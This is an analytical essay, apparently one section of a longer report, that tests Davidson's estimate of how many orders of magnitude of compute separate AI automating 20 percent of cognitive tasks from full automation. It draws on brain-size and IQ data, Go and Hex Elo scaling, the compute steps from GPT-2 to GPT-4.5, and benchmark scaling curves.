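Davidson gets his 2-OOM result by assuming that the larger brain has ten times as much to learn from. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objects that there is no evidence for this among people and would therefore halve the estimate.

The objection is correct about the human data. The 4.5 points are the gain from a larger brain with an ordinary childhood. A model ten times larger and trained on ten times the data should gain more than 110 points, since developers would not otherwise pay for the extra data. Counting the cost of that data but not its benefit overstates the gap.

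If AI gains from size as brains do, the lifetime-learning column is the right one to use. Its figures may be a little high, because a developer can divide extra compute between size and data in the best proportion. With the 2022 meta-analysis, this column gives about 1.5 OOMs for the full range. However, the language-model scores suggest that current AI doesn't gain from size as brains do.

### Go

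Estimates based on Go don't require guessing how a brain's size translates into a model's, because the learner is already a machine. Go players have Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

Davidson puts an intermediate amateur about 2,800 points below the best player in the world. From DeepMind's published results for AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, he estimates that each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 points:

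- At 700 points a doubling, crossing the range takes 4 doublings, or 1.2 OOMs.
- At 300 points, it takes 9.3 doublings, or 2.8 OOMs.

Davidson rounds this to 1 to 3 OOMs. But the gap concerns paid work, and intermediate amateurs aren't paid to play. Professional ratings start at about 2,700, and the best player has about 3,800. If the range starts at 2,400, a little below professional level, it is only 1,400 points wide. Covering it takes 2 to 4.7 doublings of compute, or 0.6 to 1.4 OOMs, which he rounds to 0.5 to 1.5.

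Redwood Research gets an even steeper slope from a single AlphaGo Zero run. Between hours 15 and 40, the program's rating rose from 2,400 to 4,000 with 2.7 times the compute, or about 1,100 points per doubling. Redwood cautions against taking this at face value, because a program partway through a long run is usually weaker than one designed for that smaller budget. The early ratings are therefore too low, which makes the climb look too fast. The final AlphaGo Zero was a larger model, and it seems to have needed more compute to reach the same ratings.

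AlphaGo Zero also searches many continuations before each move, so part of its strength comes from runtime compute. Redwood Research estimates 2 to 4 SDs of human ability per OOM of training compute for the full program, and thinks the figure might be closer to 1 SD without this search. The estimated training compute needed to cross the human range in Go therefore depends on how much search the program is allowed per move.

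### Hex

Andy Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) has a cleaner design. Jones trained many programs to play Hex, a game where two players race to connect opposite sides of a board, and varied both the compute and the board size. Until a program approached perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, or 150 per doubling. That rate is half of Davidson's lowest figure for Go. At that rate, 2,800 points would take 5.6 OOMs of compute and 1,400 points would take 2.8.

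Hex is a different game and Jones's programs were small, so his slope doesn't replace the one for Go. But comparing the two slopes shows that the return on compute can differ by a factor of two to five, even for one training method in two board games.

His results for board size bear more directly on the gap. Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about 7. Going from a 3×3 board to a 9×9 board therefore takes 7^6, or about 118,000, times as much compute (5 OOMs), with the same rules and learning method. If enlarging one simple game can spread the requirements over 5 OOMs, a similar range between the easiest and hardest parts of office work would not be surprising. However, perfect play is a harder standard than economic usefulness, and nobody has a rule for placing legal research or bookkeeping on a scale of board sizes.

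### How long AI took to cross the human range

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that collects historical evidence on AI progress, compared computers' performance with the human range in several fields. According to the summary of her data in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), computers have taken decades to go from mediocre to top human level "in field after field". This conflicts with Yudkowsky's view that an ordinary person and a genius are very close together on any wide scale of intelligence.

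Decades can be converted into compute by assuming that the computing power available to developers doubled every two years. It would then have grown by 3 OOMs in 20 years and 4.5 OOMs in 30, before counting any gain from better algorithms. That is more than Davidson's estimate for Go. The conversion is crude, because many older game programs relied on hand-written rules and on search during play, with little or no training. Years are also a poorer guide to the present, because effective compute now grows by an OOM or more a year, so a range that took decades to cross at the old pace could take a few years.

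Grace doesn't think the human range tells us much about how hard it is to build better minds. She would expect people to differ widely in performance even though their brains are nearly identical compared with other possible brains, so that similarity doesn't show that crossing the range takes little engineering. One explanation is that everyone carries some harmful mutations, which leave some brains working less well than others. Ten cars of the same model with different faults will also have very different top speeds, and measuring them won't tell an engineer how hard it is to design a faster car. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* also concludes that researchers can infer very little about the pace of AI from human variation without knowing where it comes from.

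This objection weakens the IQ calculation less than it first appears to, because Davidson uses only the part of the variation that correlates with brain size. But if mutations both shrink and damage brains, some of that part also reflects damage. The post *Scaling laws vs individual differences* gives a reason to suspect this, which is that between species it takes a very large number of extra neurons to produce a noticeable difference in intelligence.

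### One skill and many tasks

The reviewer of Davidson's report thinks the width of the gap depends on the distance between the easiest and hardest paid tasks for an AI, so the range of human ability within a single domain is the wrong kind of evidence for it. When the reviewer was writing, AI had already crossed the whole human range in many domains but had not begun to cross it in others.

An estimate based on the range of human skill in a single domain can be too high or too low. The full range includes beginners and people who never practise, so it can be much wider than the range of skill that employers pay for. Davidson's shorter range for Go addresses this problem. But a single domain also leaves out the differences in difficulty between domains, which is why Davidson treats such estimates as too low, especially the one for Go.

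The reviewer gives more weight to IQ, since it covers many kinds of thinking and people can't raise it much with practice. Someone with an IQ of 85 probably can't make money playing Go but can do some paid work, and more demanding jobs tend to require higher scores. The reviewer then imagines a graph with the IQ a task requires along the bottom and its difficulty for machines, relative to humans, up the side. Crossing the human IQ range would be enough for full automation if the two always rose together, but tasks lie all over the graph. Noticing that a customer is annoyed doesn't take a high IQ, while long multiplication in one's head is beyond most people and trivial for a machine. AI has to get from the bottom left corner to the top right, which takes longer than moving along the bottom, so the reviewer treats the IQ estimate, like the animal evidence, as a lower bound.

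Davidson makes much the same point about his own estimate. A person with an IQ of 45 can't multiply seven-digit numbers mentally, "and yet we have calculators". To allow for such differences between humans and machines, he raises his best guess based on this evidence from 1 OOM to 2 or 3, but still considers 0.5 OOM possible. The adjustment is a judgement, because neither brain volumes nor Go ratings measure how much harder some tasks are for AI than others.

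## What the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and GPT-4 suggest

OpenAI's GPT models are much closer than brains or Go programs to the AI systems whose compute Davidson wanted to estimate. Each GPT generation took far more training compute than the last, and researchers have roughly estimated how much. We can therefore estimate the gap by judging how much more one model can do than an earlier one, then guessing how many improvements of that size separate AI that can do 20 percent of tasks from AI that can do all of them. Multiplying that number by the number of OOMs of training compute between the two models gives the gap.

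### Davidson's two jumps

Davidson used the step from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-3 (2020) to estimate the gap. GPT-3 took about 100 times as much training compute, and he assumed that algorithms had become about three times as efficient, for a combined factor of 300, or about 2.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs). His "extremely rough sense" was that AI able to perform 20 percent of language-based tasks would need about two more improvements of this size to perform all of them, which makes the gap about 5 OOMs.

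In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he lowers this to about 4 because of Chinchilla scaling. GPT-3 had too little training data for its size, so a better-balanced run would have achieved the same improvement with less compute. He also thought better prompting and fine-tuning might make ability rise faster with scale. His published summary keeps the 5.

The reduction risks counting the same gain twice. Chinchilla scaling dates from 2022, so in 2020-FLOP it looks like a later software improvement, which belongs in the growth of effective compute and not in the width of the gap. Davidson partly answers this by defining 2020-FLOP as what experts in 2020 would have needed given two to five years to experiment with the larger amount of compute. Those experts would probably have found the better balance between model size and training data themselves. But anyone who accepts the 4 for this reason should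 leave Chinchilla out of software progress since 2020, and most estimates of that progress include it.

Davidson gave the GPT comparison less weight than the one with Go, where humans and machines are rated on the same scale. He also thought it underestimated the gap less, because language-based tasks cover most cognitive work. From both comparisons, he took 4 OOMs as a soft lower bound and 5 as a very tentative best guess.

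### How much compute each model took

The table keeps growth in compute apart from gains in algorithms.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Increase in compute | Algorithmic gain since the previous model | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 4e21 | | | Write a few plausible sentences, barely count to five |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3e23 | 1.9 OOMs | 0 to 0.5 OOM | Write coherent paragraphs, do basic arithmetic |
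| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1e25 | 1.8 | 1 to 2 | Write and debug complicated code, beat most high-school students in exams |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 9e25 to 4e26 | 0.6 to 1.3 | about 1.2 | Much the same as GPT-4, somewhat better |

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took the figures for GPT-2 and GPT-3 from Epoch AI's estimates and collected them in Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI* in 2024. He gives a range of 8e24 to 4e25 FLOP for GPT-4. Epoch AI has since settled on 2.1e25, based on the number of chips and the length of the run. Leaked data reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggest that around 25,000 A100 chips ran for 90 to 100 days. At Davidson's figure of 1e14 operations a second per chip, that is also about 2e25.

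GPT-4.5's training compute is harder to establish. Epoch AI's list of large models gives 6.4e25 FLOP, only three times GPT-4's, but Epoch appears to have estimated this from GPT-4.5's benchmark scores. Its method fits a curve to models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute a given score should have taken. On models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Such a figure can't show how much performance improves with extra compute, because the method already assumes a relationship between the two.

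A separate Epoch AI estimate of OpenAI's spending is based on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. An H100 does about three times the work of an A100. At the A100 speed used for GPT-4, this gives 9e25 to 4e26 FLOP, or 4 to 20 times GPT-4's compute, with a middle value of about 10 times.

The algorithmic estimates in the table are less certain than the compute estimates. Davidson assumed a threefold algorithmic gain between GPT-2 and GPT-3, while Aschenbrenner calls that step basically a simple scale-up. He estimates a total gain of 1 to 2 OOMs from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so nearly all of it comes after GPT-3. Part of his evidence is that OpenAI charged about the same for GPT-4 at release as it had for GPT-3. For GPT-4.5, the table uses the fourfold annual gain assumed in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, or a factor of 16 over two years.

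Few tests give useful scores for all four models. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, the best models scored about 5 percent in 2021, a year after GPT-3, while GPT-4 scored about 50 percent. A test hard enough to separate GPT-4 from GPT-4.5 gives GPT-2 a score near zero, so the comparison relies on impressions.

### Was GPT-4 the first of the two jumps?

The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was at least as large as the one Davidson measured. Adding the two columns gives 2.8 to 3.8 OOMs of effective compute, against his 2.5. But he counted his two jumps from the 20 percent mark, and he didn't think GPT-3 was anywhere near it, so we can't conclude that one of them has already happened.

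He placed the 20 percent mark above 1e27 2020-FLOP and probably above 1e28, partly from using GPT-2 and GPT-3 to gauge how much each OOM added. His best-guess scenario puts it at 1e32. If algorithms improved by 1 to 2 OOMs between GPT-3 and GPT-4, GPT-4's training run was equivalent to 2e26 to 2e27 2020-FLOP, which is short of the 20 percent mark on his best guess. GPT-4 could therefore help check his estimate of how much ability a jump adds, but not his guess that two such jumps are enough to get from 20 percent to full automation.

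Nobody directly measured whether GPT-4 could do 20 percent of cognitive work. Even Aschenbrenner, who expected very rapid progress, compared GPT-4 in 2024 to a smart new hire five minutes into the job. He thought it had the raw ability to do a good part of many people's work, but that it knew nothing about the company, could hardly use a computer and could work on a problem for only a few minutes at a time. That is far from being able to do a fifth of all paid cognitive work within a year of engineering.

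### Counting from GPT-4 to AGI

Situational Awareness applies the same method to a longer step. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, compute grew by a factor of 3,000 to 10,000, and better algorithms bring the total gain in effective compute to 4.5 to 6 OOMs. Aschenbrenner likens the change to going from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. He expected another 3 to 6 OOMs by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5, and argued that another improvement as large could plausibly produce AGI, by which he meant a system able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

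Aschenbrenner's 5 OOMs equal two of Davidson's jumps, but he starts counting at GPT-4. If GPT-4 fell short of 20 percent, some of those 5 OOMs are needed to reach 20 percent, and the gap is smaller than 5 OOMs. For example, if it took 2 OOMs to get from GPT-4 to 20 percent, the gap would be 3. The two counts aren't fully independent, since Davidson thanks Aschenbrenner for feedback on his report. It is also too early to judge the 2027 forecast.

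Aschenbrenner's total also leaves out a third kind of progress, which he counts separately and calls "unhobbling". It covers techniques that improve a model after the main training run, such as training on human feedback, letting the model work step by step, and giving it tools. Davidson's effective compute includes these gains because it counts every improvement in algorithms. Aschenbrenner cites an Epoch AI survey which found that such techniques often improve benchmark results as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Adding 0.7 to 1.5 OOMs for them raises the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to between 5.2 and 7.5 OOMs.

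That addition is rough, because many of these techniques help with only some tasks, whereas more training compute tends to help with everything. Teaching a model to use a calculator, for example, improves its arithmetic but does little for its prose. But leaving unhobbling out gives a worse estimate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested several versions of GPT-4 on tasks that require a model to act by itself. The underlying model completed 5 percent of the tasks, the version OpenAI released completed 20 percent, and later versions with better training, tools and supporting software reached nearly 40 percent. All of them used the same pre-training run, so none of the improvement came from more pre-training compute.

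### What GPT-4.5 showed

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 after another large increase in pre-training, the initial stage of training on text. It did not have enough chips to repeat the hundredfold increase in compute that separated earlier generations. Transformer calculates that a run with 100 times GPT-4's compute would have needed 800,000 H100s for months, and Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips, many of them in use serving customers.

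Mark Chen of OpenAI told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that the company can predict how much a model will improve with an order of magnitude more compute and better efficiency. He said GPT-4.5 matched that prediction, hence the half-step in its name. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) suggests that GPT-4.5 was probably also an attempt at a model called GPT-5. If so, the name reflects how good the model turned out to be, and generations are a poor unit for counting jumps.

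People who tried GPT-4.5 did not see an improvement like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimated that its pre-training used 10 times as much compute as GPT-4's and found the improvement limited for such an increase (quoted in Simon Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*). According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI first wrote in its technical paper that GPT-4.5 "is not a frontier model", then deleted the line within hours.

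On paper, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was nearly as large as Davidson's. GPT-4.5 had ten times the compute and 16 times the efficiency of the original GPT-4, a gain of 2.2 OOMs. One reason the step looked smaller is that by 2025 people were comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and other recent models, which already had most of the algorithmic gains. Its advantage over those models was only the extra compute, about 1 OOM. A fair test of a 2.2-OOM jump would compare GPT-4.5 with the GPT-4 of March 2023.

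GPT-4.5 also lacked the training that was then improving other models fastest. OpenAI described it as a model that doesn't think before it responds, unlike its reasoning models. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt asked whether the returns to pre-training were mostly gone, or whether the step was too small and the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) too poor to show them. He thought GPT-4.5 was perhaps the only model with solidly 10 times more effective compute, which left little to compare it with. OpenAI then turned to reinforcement learning on a smaller model, GPT-5, so comparisons across the series no longer isolated the effect of scale.

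If Karpathy's impression is right, a tenfold increase in pre-training compute brings a small improvement at this level, and more than two jumps might lie between 20 percent and full automation. Chen's view implies that the returns were as steady as before, and one model isn't enough evidence to tell which of them is right.

### Ability in standard deviations

In the Redwood Research post on the effect of a tenfold increase in effective compute, Greenblatt uses exam results rather than impressions to compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. For each exam, all of which many people have taken, he converts the two models' percentiles into standard deviations and subtracts. He estimates that the models differ by 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude in effective compute.

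The table also gives the implied width of the gap, based on the narrower of Davidson's two IQ ranges, 70 to 125, which is 3.7 SDs wide.

| Exam | GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 | OOMs needed to cross 3.7 SDs |
|---|---|---|
| AP calculus | 1.9 SDs | 1.9 to 2.9 |
| GRE verbal | 1.4 | 2.6 to 3.9 |
| LSAT (law school entry) | 1.2 | 3.1 to 4.6 |
| GRE quantitative | 1.0 | 3.7 to 5.5 |
| SAT reading and maths | 0.5 | 7.3 to 11 |

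The middle of the table is close to Davidson's 4 to 5 OOMs, but the estimate for the same pair of models ranges from 2 to 11 OOMs depending on the exam. Some of the spread is a measurement artefact, because GPT-4 scored so close to full marks on GRE verbal that the exam couldn't measure its full lead. The people who sit these exams also aren't a representative sample of all workers, so one SD on the LSAT doesn't represent the same difference in ability as one SD on the SAT.

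Redwood Research's rate of about 1 SD per OOM, or 1.2 in Greenblatt's central estimate, is based partly on these exams and has very large error bars. Greenblatt applies this rate to gains from better algorithms and assumes that each OOM also lets a developer run three times as many copies at 1.25 times the speed. Davidson's gap excludes those extra benefits because it covers only what the AI can do.

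Greenblatt also considers measuring ability by rank, where each OOM moves an AI up 20-fold, such as from 2,000th best in a profession to 100th. In a profession of 2 million people, going from the edge of the top quarter to first place takes 4.4 OOMs by rank and about 3.6 by SDs. He suspects that the SD version overestimates the speed of progress near the top of the human range and that the rank version fits better there. This affects the upper end of the gap because the hardest paid tasks may need people close to the top of their field.

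### How much depends on the eye

Davidson's estimate multiplies the size of a jump by the number of jumps needed. The compute figures support his jump size of 2.5 OOMs, but nothing measures the number of jumps. One jump would give a gap of 2.5 OOMs and three would give 7.5, a spread that covers most of his overall range of 1 to 8 OOMs.

The estimate also depends on which step is used. Two steps the size of GPT-2 to GPT-3 add up to 3.8 OOMs if the algorithms didn't improve, while two the size of GPT-3 to GPT-4 add up to 5.7 to 7.7. Someone more impressed by GPT-4 than by GPT-3 might reasonably think fewer of the larger steps are needed, but there is no rule for converting between the two.

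Davidson adds in a footnote that we may be worse at noticing differences between systems much less intelligent than us than between systems close to our level. To most adults, two toddlers a year apart seem more alike than a new graduate and an experienced engineer. If we underrate the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 for this reason, each jump is a larger improvement than it seems, and fewer than two may be needed.

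Differences between more capable models are also hard to see. Karpathy recalls a hackathon where people looked for prompts on which GPT-4 clearly beat GPT-3.5. Such prompts existed, but convincing ones were hard to find. Yet the two models score more than one standard deviation apart on the LSAT. Someone who judged the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 by an afternoon of chatting would have rated it far smaller than someone who judged it by exams, and would have concluded that the gap between 20 percent and full automation contains many more steps.

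### Can developers repeat the step?

Counting jumps assumes that developers can keep making them in the same way. Under Chinchilla scaling, a model trained with 100 times the compute needs 10 times the text. Meta trained Llama 3, whose largest version used about as much compute as GPT-4, on more than 15 trillion tokens (word fragments). One more hundredfold jump in compute would require more than 150 trillion tokens, and two would require more than 1,500 trillion.

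Situational Awareness puts Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web, at more than 100 trillion tokens, or about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. Developers can train on the same data repeatedly, but Aschenbrenner cites research that found almost no further benefit after about 16 passes. Sixteen passes over 30 trillion tokens come to about 480 trillion, enough for one jump but not two.

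He expected developers to find ways around this, such as text written by models and training by trial and error. They may well succeed, but the later jumps would then come from a different kind of training, so the ability GPT-3 gained per OOM would be a doubtful guide to those jumps.

### From language tests to paid work

The gap is defined by the share of paid work that AI can do, and a model can improve a lot on a test without that share changing much. Davidson checked his estimate against papers on how scores rise with scale. In those he had looked at, 2 OOMs of training compute raised scores on large collections of benchmarks by about 10 to 40 percent. If these are percentage points, going from a score of 20 to a score of 100 would take between 4 and 16 OOMs. But a model that answers 20 percent of the questions correctly can't necessarily do 20 percent of anyone's job, and the questions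 aren't weighted by wages.

A high price can also keep a more capable model from being used. GPT-4.5 cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o, and Fortune reports that OpenAI wasn't sure it would keep offering the model to developers in the long term. Davidson left out running costs on the assumption that an AI able to do a task would do it more cheaply than a person. That may still be true of GPT-4.5, but customers also choose between models, and a small gain in ability often won't be worth 15 times the price.

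Davidson bases one calculation on the economic value of AI instead of test scores, though he uses it only to place the 20 percent mark. The figures he found suggested that the value AI adds doubled about every two years, while the largest training runs grew tenfold over the same period. If AI could do 1 percent of tasks at 3e24 FLOP and each further tenfold increase doubled the share, it would reach 20 percent above 3e28 FLOP.

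Extending the same rule from 20 to 100 percent takes 2.3 doublings, which gives a gap of 2.3 OOMs of compute, or about 2.9 OOMs if software improves at the cautious rate he assumed. Both figures are well below the 4 or 5 OOMs he got from counting jumps. The estimate relies on market-size figures whose reliability he doubted, and on a trend from a period when AI did less than 1 percent of the work. It also assumes a steady rate of doubling, with the last tasks no harder to automate than the first.

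## How much compute separates the first benchmarks solved from the last

Counting GPT-sized jumps relies on a general impression of how much better one model is than another. Benchmarks, the standard sets of questions researchers use to compare models, provide more definite evidence. The difference in how much compute models need to do well on different benchmarks indicates how much tasks vary in difficulty for AI, and this variation determines the width of the gap.

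Benchmark scores give us two quantities. The width of a benchmark is the extra compute that takes models from a low score on it to a nearly perfect one. The spacing between benchmarks is the extra compute that takes models from mastering the first benchmark to mastering the last. Suppose models climb from 10 to 90 percent on ten different benchmarks, all between 1e24 and 1e28 FLOP. Each benchmark is 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) wide, but the spacing is zero because models master all ten at the same compute.

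The spacing between benchmarks resembles the effective FLOP gap more closely than the width of a single benchmark does. If each benchmark is a place on Moravec's map, the spacing is how far the sea must rise between covering the lowest place and covering the highest, and the width is the height difference within one place.

### The width of one benchmark

Scores usually follow an S-shaped curve when we plot them against the logarithm of training compute. They stay near zero, rise steeply, then flatten near the top. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, describe this shape with a logistic curve:

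score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is training compute in OOMs, m is the compute at which models score 50 percent, and k is the slope. Rearranging gives k(x − m) = ln(score / (1 − score)). The right-hand side is ln 9 = 2.197 at a score of 90 percent and −2.197 at 10 percent. The width from 10 to 90 percent is the difference divided by k:

width = 4.39 / k OOMs

A benchmark with a slope of 1 is therefore 4.4 OOMs wide, and one with a slope of 2 is 2.2 OOMs wide.

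We can apply this to the 2022 scaling papers behind Davidson's figure of 10 to 40 percent for each 2 OOMs. They cover BIG-Bench, a large, varied collection of language tasks, and MMLU, a set of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions. If the figure is in percentage points, a 40-point rise centred on a score of 50 goes from 30 to 70 percent, which implies a slope of 0.85 and a width of 5.2 OOMs. A 10-point rise from 45 to 55 percent implies a width of 22 OOMs, but one from 5 to 15 percent implies only 7.3, because the curve is flatter at low scores. A small gain at a low score is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is wide.

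The slope also depends on the models. Ruan and colleagues note that each combination of benchmark and model family has its own coefficients. Some training methods may never reach 90 percent. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits a similar curve to reinforcement learning, but estimates its ceiling from the data. If the ceiling is 80 percent, more compute won't raise the score to 90 without a change of method.

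Differences in slope affect the spacing too. For two benchmarks A and B, the compute between the points where models reach 90 percent on each is

spacing = (m_B − m_A) + 2.2 × (1/k_B − 1/k_A)

Two benchmarks with the same midpoint, one with a slope of 2 and the other with a slope of 0.5, reach 90 percent at compute levels 3.3 OOMs apart. A benchmark can therefore be the last that models master because its questions are hard on average, or because it includes a few very hard ones. Estimates of the compute gap between benchmarks will depend on the pass mark.

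### Extrapolating GPT-3

Davidson took his figures for the spacing from Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020). OpenAI's GPT-3 paper gave benchmark scores for eight models of different sizes, the largest being GPT-3. Finnveden sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories, including translation, reading comprehension, arithmetic and unscrambling words. He rescaled each score so that 0 meant random guessing and 1 meant the best score he thought possible. Where the paper gave human scores, he set this maximum about 5 percent above them.

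All eight models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text, far more than a small model can use efficiently, so the small models were unusually good for their size. Plotting scores against size would have made scaling look less useful than it is. Finnveden instead plotted scores against loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. He then used OpenAI's scaling laws to estimate how much compute a developer would need to reach each loss.

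Most categories improved at similar rates, and their scores started and ended at similar points. The three exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling and ANLI, a test of whether one statement is consistent with another. Small models made no progress on arithmetic and unscrambling, but larger ones improved very quickly. On ANLI, even GPT-3 had barely begun to improve. ANLI's questions were written over three rounds by people trying to fool a language model, and each new round used a model trained on the earlier questions.

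Finnveden fitted both straight lines and S-shaped curves to the scores. He left ANLI out of both extrapolations, and left arithmetic and unscrambling out of the straight-line one. He thought straight lines would be too optimistic above 90 percent, where progress tends to slow, and preferred the S-curves as a median guess. But he suspected the S-curves would bend too early, so that models would do better than the curves predicted.

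Davidson estimated from the graphs in his post that the first benchmark category passes 90 percent about 4 OOMs of compute before the last if the trends are straight lines, and about 5 OOMs before it if they are S-curves.

The top end of this range extrapolates far beyond any data. Finnveden thought that models would need at least 3 OOMs more compute than GPT-3 to approach the maximum on these benchmarks, and that 5 to 6 would more likely than not be enough. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested how far such forecasts can extrapolate. On the one benchmark it examined, forecasts of a large model's pass rate were reliable only when the fit included models within about 2 OOMs of that model's compute. By that standard, Finnveden's curves could show which categories were ahead in 2020 but could not reliably predict when the slowest would finish.

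### Davidson's adjustments

Davidson first removes text completion, because predicting the next word is almost exactly what GPT models are trained to do. This lowers his estimate to about 4 orders of magnitude.

The definition of the effective FLOP gap also supports removing text completion. The gap starts when AI can do 20 percent of tasks, not when it can do the first one. The S-curve extrapolation covers ten categories, so if we count them equally, the gap should start when models master the second. Removing text completion shortens the spacing, so it must be the first category to pass 90 percent. Taking it out therefore moves the starting point to the second category.

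Omitting ANLI has the opposite effect. GPT-3 did worst on that category, so including it would probably have moved the end of the range later. Adding benchmarks can widen the gap between the first and last but never narrow it, so any estimate of this kind depends on how many benchmarks someone happened to include.

Davidson then lowers his estimate from 4 to about 3 OOMs because Finnveden's work predates Chinchilla scaling. As with the same adjustment to the GPT comparison, this risks counting the gain again as software progress. Better scaling laws also may not narrow the spacing. If they save the same proportion of compute at every scale, every benchmark's curve shifts by the same amount and the spacing doesn't change. It narrows only if the proportion saved grows with scale.

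It probably grows, but it is hard to say by how much. In the comments on Finnveden's 2022 update, *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, a reader overlaid the old and new scaling curves and estimated by eye that a result needing 1e27 FLOP under the old laws would need 1e25 under the new ones. Finnveden replied that this estimate left out a correction he had already made for larger models, and that the two sets of loss figures were hard to compare. Davidson's reduction of 1 OOM is a guess at this quantity.

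Finally, Davidson adds 2 OOMs because he expects paid work to vary more than benchmarks do. Researchers choose benchmarks that are neither trivial nor hopeless for current models, which keeps their difficulties close together. Finnveden gave the same reason for the similar scores across his categories. Paid work isn't selected this way, and much of it involves more than language. With this addition, Davidson's best guess is about 5 OOMs, and he thinks the gap is more than 3.

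The adjustments cancel out, so his final estimate is the same as the one he read off the S-curves. The last adjustment matters most, and the benchmark data don't determine its size. Without it, the estimate would be 3 OOMs.

Benchmarks may also be harder than ordinary work, because their makers often keep only the questions that an existing model got wrong, as with ANLI. Finnveden worried that if this continued, benchmarks would consist of narrow problems that are unusually hard for AI and rarely come up in practice. Still, he expected that a model with near-perfect scores on his benchmarks could automate much customer service, personal assistance and research assistance, but probably not most economic activity. If he is right, mastering the last benchmark falls well short of full automation, and Davidson was right to add something for the remaining work.

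### How the extrapolation fared

The first test came in 2022 with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens. Finnveden compared its scores with the curves he had fitted to GPT-3. PaLM was on trend for common sense and reading, above it for SuperGLUE (a set of language-understanding tests), and below it for text completion, question answering and working out what pronouns refer to. The average was almost exactly on trend, though he gave this little importance because he had weighted the categories arbitrarily. He also expected algorithms to have improved in the two years since GPT-3, which would make PaLM's scores slightly disappointing for its effective compute.

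PaLM also made large gains on ANLI. Finnveden did not find this surprising, since models often improve quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. But the gains show that a benchmark can look almost impossible at one scale and become tractable soon afterwards, which makes it especially hard to predict how much compute the last benchmark will need.

In 2023, PaLM 2 was also close to the trend, although its exact position was unclear because its size was known only from a leak. GPT-4 was harder to check because OpenAI had published its scores on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks in the extrapolation. It did better than expected on grade-school science questions, worse on a pronoun test called WinoGrande and on a reading test that involves arithmetic, and as expected on predicting how everyday events continue. Its average score was again on trend, or slightly below it after allowing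 for better algorithms.

These checks support the average curve much more than the spacing between benchmarks. An average can stay on trend while some benchmarks run ahead and others fall behind, as happened with both PaLM and GPT-4. The pass mark also matters. On the updated curves, an average score of 90 percent is about 1 OOM beyond the models of 2023 and 95 percent is about 3 OOMs beyond them, so raising the pass mark by five points adds about 2 OOMs.

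Ho and colleagues cite a 2024 study by David Owen, which found that training compute predicts language models' benchmark scores moderately well. They also report his point that forecasting is especially hard before models reach the steep part of the curve relating scores to compute. Models haven't yet reached that part on the hardest benchmarks, so forecasts are weakest at the upper end of the gap.

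### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Finnveden's categories all came from a single paper and a single moment. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the study by Ho and colleagues that put 179 models on one capability scale, also estimates the difficulty of 38 benchmarks that researchers released between 2016 and 2025. It uses the same logistic curve, but with capability in place of compute:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

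C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50 percent when C equals D. The spacing between two benchmarks is the difference between their values of D, and each benchmark's width is 4.39/α.

The units are arbitrary, so the researchers fix the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The fit predicts that a model needs a capability of 2.2 to score 90 percent on WinoGrande, about the level of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025. A benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 10 would reach 90 percent at about the same capability, despite being much harder for an average model. Its scores would rise from 10 to 90 percent over a tenth of the capability range that WinoGrande requires.

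To convert these units into compute, Ho and colleagues measured how capability rose with training compute within three families of Meta's Llama models. On average, a tenfold increase in compute added 0.39 units. The gain ranged from 0.28 to 0.46 across families, and the researchers could not explain why the newest family gained so much less than the other two.

The study also found that the most capable models gained about 0.55 units a year. Dividing by 0.39 gives 1.4 OOMs of effective compute a year, which is within the range of growth rates in the opening section. Progress may be faster now, because the study found that the annual gain roughly doubled in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units. The higher figure implies 1.8 OOMs a year. However, in simulations with no acceleration, the same method wrongly detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time.

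A single capability number leaves out differences between developers. The fit overestimated the score of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, and underestimated that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a test of identifying places from images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The order in which models solve benchmarks therefore depends partly on what developers choose to train for and partly on how much compute each task requires.

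### Recent benchmarks have risen much faster

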